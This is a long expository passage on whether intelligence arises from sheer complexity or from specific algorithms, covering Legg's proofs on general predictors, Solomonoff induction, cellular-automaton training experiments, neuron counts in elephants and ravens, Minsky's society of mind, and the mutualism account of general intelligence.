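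The defenders are right about the essay's logic, since resembling a brain is not enough to make a network intelligent. But the critics seem right about what he expected. His list included running neural networks on powerful hardware, but he left it out when he named the plans that would work, and he warned that hopes without insight are usually unjustified.

Hillis had already tried simulated evolution on a much smaller problem, sorting numbers. In the 1980s he evolved sorting programs by letting the fastest and most accurate ones reproduce, with occasional mutations. After tens of thousands of generations the programs were very efficient, but he did not understand in detail how they worked. Each was still a definite pattern of comparisons and exchanges, and therefore an algorithm. So when people build something that works without understanding it, it may still contain an algorithm, and its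 success does not make "it emerged" an explanation.

Brewers were in a similar position. They made beer for thousands of years without knowing about enzymes, but their skill was not evidence that fermentation lacked a chemical explanation. Their ignorance mattered most when something went wrong. Hillis admitted that if his simulation had not produced working programs, he would have had very little idea how to fix it. Brewers whose beer turned sour could throw it away and try again, but they could not find out why it had soured until Louis Pasteur examined spoiled drinks under a microscope and found the wrong microbes growing in them.

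## Whether more complexity brings more intelligence

One of the five plans that Yudkowsky criticised was to wait for the internet to become complex enough. This is the boldest form of the threshold view, since the internet would start to think without anyone designing it to. The internet certainly has many interacting parts, since billions of devices constantly exchange messages.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Say Not "Complexity"*, recalls hearing many people predict that the internet would "wake up" once it was "sufficiently complex", but he does not name them or give their reasons. Most of the essay is about a conversation with Marcello, who competed in mathematical olympiads and later worked with him on AI. Yudkowsky asked how an AI might work out for itself how to solve a Rubik's Cube. It would have to invent the "macro", a series of moves with a known and useful effect. Marcello began to answer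 that the AI needed complexity to do one thing and complexity to do another. When Yudkowsky told him not to use the word, Marcello objected that "there's got to be some amount of complexity that does it."

Marcello was right in a sense, because any machine that can solve the cube has some complexity, just as it has some weight. But a machine that turns the faces at random could be just as complex, so knowing the amount of complexity would not help anyone build a machine that invents macros. The two of them later agreed to say "magic" whenever they came to a step they didn't understand, to remind themselves that they still had to explain it.

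The prediction about the internet has a similar weakness. The internet has grown enormously since 2007 and shows no sign of thinking. Many people now use capable AI systems over it, but companies deliberately trained those systems to be capable. A believer can reply that the threshold is higher still, but unless they name a level and justify it, no amount of growth could prove them wrong.

### How complex a general predictor must be

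A mathematical proof seems to support a more precise version of the threshold view. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked how complex a program must be to predict many different sequences. He measured complexity as Kolmogorov did, by the length of the shortest program that produces a thing.

Each sequence in Legg's proof is an endless string of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. A predictor is a program that reads the string so far and guesses the next bit. It learns a sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong. Legg put no limit on the time, memory or data a predictor could use.

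A very simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a sequence of a million random bits followed by endless 0s has a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits, but the predictor "always guess 0" makes no mistakes after the millionth bit. A short program that looks for repetition can also learn a sequence that repeats a random string forever, however long the string is.

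However, for every predictor there is some sequence on which it gets every bit wrong. To build that sequence, you write down the opposite of the predictor's guess at each step. For example, if the predictor guesses 0 at the start and then repeats the last bit it saw, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on.

| Step | Bits so far | Guess | Bit you write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
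| 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 101 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence is 101010..., and the predictor is wrong at every step. To generate such a sequence for any predictor, a program needs only a copy of the predictor and a few extra lines that run it and flip each guess. The extra lines are the same length for every predictor, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.

You could try to repair the predictor by adding a second method, which starts by guessing 1 and then always guesses the opposite of the last bit. The improved predictor follows whichever method has made fewer mistakes so far, and repeats the last bit if they are tied. It soon learns 101010..., but the opposing program can flip its guesses to produce 110011001100..., so it is again wrong every time. Adding more methods only changes which sequence defeats the predictor. Random guessing doesn't help much either, because the opposing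 program can work out which bit the predictor is less likely to guess and write that one. The predictor then does no better than chance.

Legg's main result follows from this. Suppose a predictor *p* can learn every sequence with complexity up to *n*. Some sequence *s* defeats it, so *s* must have complexity greater than *n*. But *s* is at most slightly more complex than *p*. If *K* stands for complexity and *c* for the length of the few extra lines, then

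*n* < *K*(*s*) ≤ *K*(*p*) + *c*, and therefore *K*(*p*) > *n* − *c*.

So a predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity *n* must have a complexity of about *n* or more. Legg also proved that slightly more than *n* is enough. For *n* = 1,000, a predictor can do it with about 1,021 bits, plus a fixed amount that does not depend on *n*.

### Why added complexity need not add ability

Legg proved that this kind of generality requires complexity, but not that complexity is sufficient for it. The predictor he constructed illustrates this. It runs every program of up to *n* bits in parallel. Some of these programs keep producing bits for ever and others get stuck, and no general method can tell which are which. Legg therefore gave the predictor the number of programs that never get stuck. The predictor waits until that many programs have each produced enough bits, finds one whose output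 matches the sequence so far, and copies its next bit.

Nearly all of this predictor's complexity is in that one number, which takes about *n* bits to write down. Replacing it with a random number of the same length almost certainly leaves the predictor about as complex, but makes it worse at predicting. If the new number is too large, the predictor will wait for ever for programs that are stuck. With too small a number, it may stop waiting before the slowest programs have produced their bits, and never learn their sequences.

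Yudkowsky discussed the same mistake in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), a reply to people who thought that an AI sealed off from the world could not improve itself. They argued that such a program can never increase its Kolmogorov complexity, since anyone can reproduce its later states by running the original program again, and that it would need more complexity to solve harder problems.

They started from a true statement, that anything able to solve all problems of complexity *N* must have a complexity of about *N* or more. They inferred that adding complexity increases the range of problems a system can solve. Yudkowsky called this a non sequitur, since "swallowing a bucket of random bits" also increases complexity. Similarly, a library with a million books needs shelves for a million books, but adding shelves does not add books.

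Yudkowsky also pointed out that these proofs only set an upper limit. For example, no program can determine for every other program whether it will eventually stop. A program of a given size could at best do this for programs up to about its own size, and he expected real programs to fall far short of that. He said he would "drop dead of shock" if a program of size 500 could do it for all programs up to size 50.

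*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a real system that fits his argument. This Google DeepMind program learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess and the training method are easy to describe, so a fairly short program could reproduce the trained network by repeating the training. In Kolmogorov's sense the network is therefore simple, even though its weights fill megabytes and it plays better than any person. A network of the same size with random weights would be far more complex and play terribly.

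Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, has an even shorter description. Many researchers regard it as an ideal predictor.

1. Consider every possible program that could be generating the data.
2. Give each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length.
3. Discard the programs whose output does not match the data so far.
4. Let the remaining programs vote on the next bit, according to their weights.

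This method quickly learns to predict any sequence that a program can generate. Its expected squared errors add up to at most about 0.69 for each bit of the source's complexity, by a standard bound that appears in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026). For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, the total is at most about 69, however long the sequence is.

Solomonoff induction does not contradict Legg's result, because no computer can run it. Computing its predictions exactly would require determining which programs will eventually produce another bit, and no program can do that in every case.

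Suwandi studied learned predictors that only approximate an ideal of this kind. A source that takes one more bit to describe has half the weight in the predictor's average error, so the error on that source can be twice as large for the same average. An approximation can therefore have a low average error and still do badly on complex sources. The problem can be worse for a system that chooses its own actions, because its planning may lead it into situations that were rare in training and where its predictions are too optimistic.

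Legg's result also matters less in practice than it seems to, because the sequences that demand a complex predictor all take an extraordinarily long time to generate, as he noted himself. He described one short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program can, from some point on, produce the *n*th bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. That covers any sequence we are likely to meet. After reading *n* bits, the predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and uses the first one that matches the bits it has read. After only 100 bits, this takes more than 10⁶⁰ steps.

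So a very general predictor can be simple if it is allowed to be impractically slow. Real systems have to answer quickly, so they need to store shortcuts that would take too long to rediscover each time. This is probably a better explanation of why useful predictors are large. Legg noted that his theorem still holds if the measure of complexity includes computing time, since flipping a guess takes almost no time.

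Another of Legg's conclusions is closer to Loosemore's doubts about designing AI from theory. For *n* above roughly 1,000, nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity *n*. If such a proof existed, a short program could find it by searching through all possible proofs and then print the predictor. The predictor would then have a short description, which Legg had shown to be impossible. He inferred that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This limit on proof applies only to guarantees that include the extremely slow sequences. Legg's short, slow predictor has been proved to learn all the others.

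### Simple hypotheses and weak hypotheses

Solomonoff induction favours short programs, and many AI researchers think that a preference for simple hypotheses is the key to learning from few examples. In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett (2024) argues that simplicity does not cause good learning either. Writing a hypothesis differently can change how simple it is without changing what it allows, and its success on new cases depends on what it allows.

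Suppose you learn that the numbers 2, 4 and 8 are allowed and that 3 and 7 are not. "Even number" and "power of two" both fit. "Even number" is the weaker hypothesis in Bennett's sense, because it allows more numbers. Which is simpler depends on the language used to state them. In a language with one symbol for powers of two and no word for "even", "power of two" would be shorter, but "even number" would still allow more numbers.

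Bennett proves that in a language with a symbol for every possible fact, one symbol is enough to express any hypothesis. All hypotheses are then equally simple, so choosing the simplest does not help you find one that generalises. Real languages have a limited number of symbols. If weak hypotheses happen to have short expressions, simple hypotheses will tend to generalise well, but not because they are simple. Bennett compares this with ambulances. People picked up by an ambulance are more likely to die than other people, mainly because they are badly injured.

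He thinks simple hypotheses often do generalise well because natural selection and human designers both favour versatility. They tend to produce brains and programming languages in which the most widely useful constraints are quick to express.

Bennett reports that choosing weak hypotheses over simple ones improved the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent in earlier experiments on binary arithmetic. His 2023 paper about those experiments gives the result as 1.1 to 5 times the rate, which would be an improvement of 10 to 400 per cent. His proof that weakness is the best guide also assumes that every task in his formal system is equally likely. If the puzzles you meet are usually about powers of two, "power of two" is the better guess.

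Bennett's argument is about the complexity of hypotheses, not the size of the systems that use them. A small program and a human brain can both use the hypothesis "even number". His result therefore neither supports nor refutes the claim that larger systems are more intelligent.

### Learning from complex data

Other researchers have varied the complexity of a system's training data. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained separate copies of GPT-2, an early language model, on the simple cellular automata that Israeli and Goldenfeld had studied. Each copy learned from patterns produced by a single rule to predict either the next row of cells or the row five steps later. The researchers then kept the network's inner layers fixed and trained only its input and output layers on new tasks.

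Two tasks used coloured shapes that changed according to a hidden pattern. In the easy version only the colours changed, and in the hard version the shapes also turned and moved. Another task was to predict the next move in games between strong chess players. The last was to find the best move in Nim, a game in which players take objects from heaps. Zhang and colleagues compared the results with the complexity of the original patterns, which they measured by counting distinct substrings.

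| Later task | What they measured | Correlation with complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Easy shape puzzles | Speed of learning | 0.73 |
| Nim | Speed of learning | 0.63 |
| Chess | Accuracy | 0.44 |
| Hard shape puzzles | Speed of learning | 0.39 |

Networks trained on more complex patterns tended to do better on every task, but complexity accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation in results on the harder puzzles. Some chaotic rules gave poor results on chess and the hard puzzles, perhaps because their patterns were too close to noise. These included Rule 146, although its long runs of 1s are predictable. When the researchers shuffled the order of the rows but left each row unchanged, the networks learned the easy puzzles much more slowly. The networks had apparently benefited from how the patterns developed over time, as well as from the complexity of each row.

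Each row depends only on the row before it, so a network could succeed by learning one small rule. Yet networks trained on complex patterns attended more to earlier rows. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these networks had learned more elaborate methods, which also helped with the later tasks. They conjecture that creating intelligence "may require only exposure to complexity".

That conjecture goes well beyond their results. Their networks also had a suitable design, a training method and further practice on each task, and most of them still found the best move in Nim no more than 20 per cent of the time. The experiment is also evidence against the threshold view. The networks in the main comparison had the same number of units and connections, so the differences between them came from what training had done to their weights. Size did help when Zhang's group compared networks with 67,000,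 85 million and 708 million weights. On a complex rule, the larger networks needed less data to reach a low error.

Finzi and colleagues have since proposed a measure that may explain why some complex patterns are more useful to learn from than others. They divide the information in data into a random part and a structural part, and call the structural part epiplexity. It is the part that an observer with limited computing power can learn and use. One can estimate it roughly by plotting a network's error during training and measuring the area between the curve and its final level. The area is small if the network learns everything right away or never learns anything.

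Researchers trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a rule. With rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, the models learned almost immediately. With rule 30, which is chaotic, they made no progress. With rule 54, which produces moving patterns that collide, they improved slowly throughout training. All three rules are equally short, so Kolmogorov complexity hardly distinguishes them, but only rule 54 had much structure for the models to learn. In natural data, the researchers found more of this structure in text than in chess games or images. More than 99 per cent of the information in their image data was random detail.

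In another experiment with rule 54, the best model became simpler when it had more computing power. One type of model had to give the final row directly, and the other could work through the rows in between. With little computing power, the direct type did better, probably by learning what the moving patterns do when they collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step type suddenly did better, probably because it had learned just to apply the short rule repeatedly, and the amount of structure in the best model dropped sharply. Finzi's group expects this to be unusual in natural data, where more computing power normally lets a model find more structure.

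Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, tested whether such patterns can help with ordinary language. They generated patterns on grids in which a small, randomly chosen neural network sets the rule for each cell, and trained language models on them before training the models on text, mathematics or computer code. For most of their models, this reduced perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, by 4 to 6 per cent. Training first on the patterns also worked better than training first on ten times as much ordinary text. The gains on reasoning tests were uneven. The share of school mathematics problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent, and one programming test showed no statistically significant gain.

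Matching the complexity of the patterns to what the models learned next was more useful than making the patterns as complex as possible. Lee and colleagues measured complexity by how far a standard program could compress the patterns. Models later trained on web text gained most from patterns that compressed to no less than half their original size. For models later trained on code, the best patterns compressed to between 30 and 40 per cent of their original size, and the code itself compressed to about 32 per cent.

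A network can learn almost nothing from random noise. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) found that passing noise through randomly chosen computations makes it more useful for training, and that repeating the process under carefully controlled conditions improves it further. The computations add learnable patterns that the noise lacked.

### Neurons in different species

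Animals offer another test, because their brains are made of broadly similar cells in very different numbers. Elephants have more brain cells than people, so they should be far more intelligent if intelligence depended only on the number of parts.

Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted the neurons in the brain of one adult male African elephant. The table compares their result with average figures for people and with a count by Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) for the raven, a member of the crow family. Birds do not have a layered cerebral cortex like ours, so the raven's figure covers the pallium, the corresponding part of a bird's brain.

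| Species | Brain mass | All neurons | Neurons in the cortex or pallium | Neurons elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | 251 billion |
| Human | about 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16.3 billion | 70 billion |
| Raven | about 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion | 1 billion |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but 97.5 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps to control movement and contributes to thinking. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that elephants may need so many neurons there to control the trunk or to process the very low sounds they use to communicate. The elephant's cortex weighs about twice as much as ours but has only a third as many neurons, because its neurons are much larger and more widely spaced. It has about 10,800 neurons under each square millimetre of its surface,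 compared with 80,000 in people.

Herculano-Houzel's group concludes that the number of neurons in the cortex, rather than in the whole brain, correlates with humans' superior abilities. A defender of the threshold view could set the threshold at some number of cortical neurons. But the claim would then depend on where the neurons are and what they connect to, so it would no longer hold for a system "whatever its organisation".

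Ravens also show how much a small brain can do. In one test of self-control, an animal sees food inside a transparent tube and has to reach in through the open end instead of pushing at the side. Ravens did as well as great apes. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* attributes the crow family's success to the large number of neurons in the pallium. This makes the result less surprising for a 14-gram brain, but it does not explain why ravens equalled apes, which have many times more neurons.

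Measures of brain size have a mixed record too. One of the best known compares an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. Human brains are about seven times the expected size, and African elephant brains are 1.3 times. But *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that capuchin monkeys score higher than gorillas, which does not match their abilities. Plain brain size does better in some comparisons. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* cites research in which it was strongly related to self-control and to a combined score on several mental tests.

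When researchers gave zoo carnivores a puzzle box with food inside, species with large brains for their bodies opened it more often, and species with large brains in absolute terms also tended to do better. Bears did best, although a brown bear has only about as many neurons in its cortex as a cat.

In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) argue against an estimate that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had as many neurons as some monkeys and might have been about as clever. They accept that neuron counts are related to ability but consider the relation too noisy to infer an extinct animal's behaviour. They knew of only one study that had compared measured neuron counts with behaviour while properly allowing for how closely the species are related. It found that birds with more neurons, in absolute terms and relative to body size, more often invent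 new ways of feeding in the wild.

Body size complicates all of these comparisons. Caspar and colleagues calculated that body size accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation among mammals in the number of neurons in the forebrain, which includes the cortex, and about 90 per cent among primates. People have roughly as many as expected for a primate of our size, and ravens are also typical for their group of birds. Some of the extra neurons in large animals may therefore serve their larger bodies. The same researchers had previously cited whales as having more cortical neurons than people but no greater ability. They withdrew that example after a new count in a minke whale suggested the earlier figures were much too high.

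Comparing members of one species avoids some of these problems, because their brains are organised in much the same way. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes in overall number of neurons* found that guppies bred for larger brains also have more neurons, and there is evidence that these fish perform better on mental tests. Researchers found no link between neuron number and ability in laboratory mice. Studies of people, which have to estimate neuron numbers indirectly, suggest a moderate effect that differs between men and women. The guppy paper lists other things that affect how much information a brain can process, including the number of connections, the distances between neurons and the speed of their signals. More neurons probably help when the rest of the brain can use them, but even within a species, neuron number is far from a reliable measure of intelligence.

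## One general method or many special ones

If intelligence consists of useful algorithms, there could be thousands of them, each suited to a particular kind of problem, or a few general methods that people and machines use for almost everything.

### The case for many

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued for many special methods in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. He pictured the mind as a large collection of simple, unintelligent processes, which he called agents. For example, when a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder does little more than switch on other agents that find a block, pick it up and put it on top. In the book's *Prologue*, Minsky wrote that such agents produce true intelligence when they join "in certain very special ways". In a later section, *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, he wrote that the power of intelligence comes from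 "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle".

Minsky learned this partly by trying, with Seymour Papert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to build a robot that could see blocks and stack them. *Examining the Society of Mind* quotes him recalling that no single method worked well by itself. The robot could rarely work out an object's shape from vision alone, so it also needed knowledge about which objects were likely to be there.

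A society of agents needs some way to choose among them, which the calculator with a million functions lacked. Minsky proposed adding agents that act as managers. If you pour water from a short, wide jar into a tall, thin one, a young child usually thinks there is now more water. On Minsky's account, the child has one agent that detects the height, another that detects the width and a third that records that no water was added, but the height agent overrides the others. An older child has gained a manager that disregards height and width when they conflict, so the child relies on the record that no water was added.

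The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby reached a similar view by thinking about evolution. Tooby and Cosmides (2015) reject the assumption that the mind consists mostly of general-purpose mechanisms that learn and reason the same way about every subject. They think natural selection built specialised circuits for problems our ancestors faced repeatedly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* compares such a mind to a Swiss Army knife.

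Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a D has a 3 on the back. The answer is D and 7, and usually fewer than a quarter of people get it right. But about three-quarters succeed when the rule is that beer drinkers must be over a certain age, and the cards show what four people are drinking or how old they are.

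The two puzzles have the same logical form, so a purely general reasoner should find them equally hard. Cosmides argued in 1989 that people do better on the second because evolution gave them a mechanism for catching cheats. But Dan Sperber and others later got people to do much better on puzzles unrelated to cheating, by wording them so that people would notice the cards that mattered. The experiments show that content affects how well people reason, but they don't settle whether we have a special mechanism for catching cheats.

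### The case for one or a few

People have also solved problems that none of their ancestors faced. Nobody built a nuclear reactor before 1942, so evolution cannot have given us a mechanism specifically for building one. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares handaxes with reactors and cites this as evidence that intelligence relies on general principles. Neuroscientists have also not found a separate brain area for each invention.

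Anyone who thinks intelligence consists of many special methods also has to explain how brains invent new ones, and part of the explanation may be quite general. The supplement's example is choosing between hypotheses. To many people, "my neighbour is a witch; she did it" sounds simpler than the equations that govern electricity. Solomonoff's measure of simplicity, which applies in any subject, is the length of a program. By that measure the equations are much simpler, because a short program can work out their consequences, while a program that simulated a witch would be enormous.

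The handaxe argument is strong evidence against a separate mechanism for each task, but people may build reactors by putting old mechanisms to new uses. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, point out that people are very good at ancient tasks such as finding their way around and poor at long sums in their heads. One would expect this if brains use the abilities they have to imitate those they lack, for example by picturing an abstract problem. Reactor builders could also draw on centuries of written physics, which handaxe makers lacked.

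The computer scientist Richard Sutton used the history of AI to argue for general methods in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers kept building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helped at first, but those programs eventually lost to ones that relied on search and learning, which improve as computers get faster. A chess program searches by trying each legal move, then each possible reply, and so on for several moves. It scores the positions it reaches and works backwards, assuming each player will choose the best move available. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 largely by searching very deeply, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how chess masters think.

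Much the same happened in speech recognition, where programs that learned statistics from recordings beat programs that relied on knowledge of the sounds of speech. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) repeats a joke by Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of the statistical approach, that his system improved every time he fired a linguist.

These victories relied more on human design than the joke suggests. Deep Blue scored positions using thousands of features that its builders had chosen, some with the help of grandmasters. The networks that transformed image recognition had a built-in assumption that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Astral Codex Ten attributes OpenAI's success to a "giant blob of intelligence" with plenty of data and computing power, but adds that the blob must be cleverly arranged.

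Search and learning are also algorithms. A chess search and the procedure that adjusts a network's weights both follow steps as definite as those of Euclid's algorithm. Sutton's history is evidence against writing the whole of an intelligent system by hand, but not against the algorithmic view.

Sutton also thought that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and that researchers should build in only the methods that can discover those contents. He and Minsky could both be right, because a short learning algorithm may fill a network with many special methods. Researchers have found collections of rules of thumb inside some trained networks. Evolution is a precedent, since natural selection is a simple procedure that produced eyes, kidneys and wings.

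### Evidence that could decide

Salamon and colleagues tried to identify the evidence that would show whether efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from a few simple principles. Solomonoff induction is both simple and general, but no computer can run it, so it leaves open whether a practical method could be both.

The "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready limit how general any method can be. Averaged over every possible world, no learning method predicts better than any other, because each method's predictions are right in some worlds and wrong in others. A method can do better in our world only because its predictions suit it. So if one method works for many subjects, those subjects must have some regularities in common. Salamon and colleagues conclude that general intelligence depends on such regularities.

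They then looked at three areas where someone or something has produced intelligence or increased it.

| Area | Signs of simple, general principles | Signs of many special solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Animal evolution | Larger brains tend to go with more ability, and complex learning evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates | People are far better at seeing than at mental arithmetic |
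| Human culture | The scientific method and markets made whole communities more capable | So did potato farming, plastics and Arabic numerals |
| AI research | Bayesian networks, which link causes and effects by probabilities, work in many subjects | PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, does one job |

Salamon and colleagues thought brain size was informative because growing a brain means making more of the same tissue. If intelligence were a list of unrelated tricks, more of that tissue would not help, just as no simple change to the first half of a phone book produces the numbers in the second half. They concluded that the evidence weakly favoured simple principles.

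The argument from brain size works only against tricks that genes must specify one by one, not against tricks that an animal learns, because a larger brain may have room to learn more of them. The comparisons between species also showed that brain size is an unreliable guide to ability.

They also expected that if intelligence had simple principles, human-level AI would probably come from a conceptual breakthrough, and that otherwise it would come gradually, from systems nobody understood well. Today's AI is a mixture of the two, because a student can learn the training procedure in a few weeks, but even the engineers who built a large network cannot say what most of its weights do.

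Another possibility, raised in an online forum debate, is that there is one general algorithm but it is useless without a large store of knowledge. One participant asked readers to imagine that they had forgotten noughts and crosses, were told the rules, and had an hour to think before playing a machine that moves at random. They would probably win easily, having worked out, for example, that the centre square is valuable. He thought this required an algorithm that can plan with any new concept, even one the thinker has only just formed. Such an algorithm would be far too elaborate for simple problems and worthwhile only for a mind that already had a rich model of the world and many rules of thumb. If it were useful on a small scale, he argued, programmers would have discovered it long ago and would use it everywhere.

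His opponent replied that programmers had discovered general methods long ago. Computers have been able to run any algorithm for decades, and researchers have combined them with general planning methods many times, with modest results. He thought most progress comes from accumulating good content. In his view, other animals may have much the same basic learning methods as we do, and humans pulled ahead because language and culture let them pass on what they learned. Even the person who works out noughts and crosses in an hour already knows what a game is and what it means to follow a rule.

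Like proponents of the threshold view, the first participant claims that ability appears only above a certain level of complexity. But he specifies that the store of knowledge must be complex, and which algorithm must use it. His claim, unlike his opponent's, also implies that the ability to handle unfamiliar subjects will improve fairly suddenly as knowledge accumulates. If it improves smoothly instead, there is little reason to believe in the threshold.

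### Why people's test scores go together

A large body of psychological evidence seems to favour a single general ability. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022), in *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"*, describe the correlations he found as exclusively positive. Later researchers have found the same pattern with all kinds of tests. For example, Astral Codex Ten gives a correlation of 0.72 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation) between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test.

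Spearman explained the correlations among test scores with a single underlying ability, which he called *g*, for general intelligence. Statisticians estimate *g* by finding the one number per person that best accounts for these correlations, but psychologists disagree about whether that number measures anything in the brain. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, compare two possibilities. *g* could be like temperature, which causes the readings on several poor thermometers, or like an economic index, which summarises many figures but doesn't cause them.

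Researchers have proposed many candidates for the cause, including brain size, working memory and the speed of nerve signals. None is generally accepted. Astral Codex Ten puts the correlation between brain size and intelligence at only about 0.2.

Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that there is no general ability, and that test scores correlate because any two tests draw on some of the same basic processes. Critics objected that some tests with little in common correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, even though the two tasks seem closely related.

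Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed that abilities start out unrelated and help one another to grow. A better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, for instance, and good strategies make better use of memory. They call this mutualism, after the relationship between species that benefit each other, and borrowed their equation from ecology:

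d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is a person's level in one ability, and the left-hand side is how fast that level is growing. The constant *a*ᵢ sets the pace of growth, and *K*ᵢ is the level the ability would reach without help from other abilities, which depends on genes and environment. The first term on the right makes the ability grow quickly and then level off at *K*ᵢ. The second adds up the help from every other ability *j*, where *M*ᵢⱼ is how strongly *j* helps *i*.

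Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when

*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ.

So each ability ends at its own limit plus the help from the others. Suppose there are only two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning, and each helps the other with a strength of 0.5.

| Person | Limit for vocabulary | Limit for reasoning | Final vocabulary | Final reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
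| Ben | 6 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Cara | 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

Ben and Ann have the same limit for reasoning, but Ben becomes better at it because of his vocabulary. Ben and Cara both beat Ann at everything, for different reasons, and no single quantity inside them corresponds to *g*.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. When they drew the limit of each ability at random and independently, and let no ability help another, the scores did not correlate. When they let every pair of abilities help each other with a strength of 0.05, the correlations rose to about 0.5. A standard analysis of these scores produced one general factor, although the simulation did not contain one. They got almost the same result when they removed the help and made each person's limits correlate, as the limits would if they had a single cause.

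In this model, *g* is weakly emergent. It is a useful summary of the whole system but isn't one of its parts, and the equation shows where it comes from.

### Telling a single cause from mutualism

Test scores from a single occasion cannot always distinguish the two theories. If every ability helps every other equally, mutualism predicts exactly the pattern of correlations that a single cause affecting every test equally would produce.

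Van der Maas and colleagues thought the best evidence against mutualism would be a measurable quantity that correlates perfectly with *g*. A strong general factor in infants would also count against it, because under mutualism the correlations develop as abilities interact. The psychologist Gilles Gignac has argued that the factor is stable by about age three. This is some evidence for a single cause, but the mutualism model can partly account for it. If the helping strength is 0.065 instead of 0.05, the correlations peak before average ability has risen much.

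Following people over time is more promising, because only mutualism requires each ability to speed up the other's growth. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 on vocabulary and on puzzles that involved completing a visual pattern, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. People who began with better vocabularies improved more at the puzzles, and people who began better at the puzzles improved more in vocabulary. Mutualism fitted the results much better than a single general factor did, and also better than the theory that reasoning helps people acquire knowledge but knowledge doesn't help them reason. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the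 same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8.

However, a pattern like this can appear even when neither ability affects the other. Two children might have the same reasoning score, though one has a much larger vocabulary. If a common ability affects both scores, the child with the larger vocabulary probably scored below her usual level in reasoning. Her reasoning score will therefore tend to rise next time, even if her vocabulary does nothing to help.

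Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, examined a newer study of 160 Chinese schoolchildren that was also presented as support for mutualism. They did not have the original data, so they simulated data with the same correlations. When they ran the analysis backwards in time, the effects stayed positive, whereas a real positive effect should have turned negative. A model in which neither ability influenced the other also fitted the data very well. Sorjonen had raised similar objections to Kievit's 2017 study. These results remove much of the best support for mutualism, but they do not refute it.

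*Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026) reports a difficulty for the rival theory that a child's abilities grow because one general capacity is growing. In four studies of children in Greek-speaking schools, *g* was strong each time the children were tested but had very little to do with how individual children changed. In one of the studies, the children who improved across many tasks in the first year were not the ones who did so in the second.

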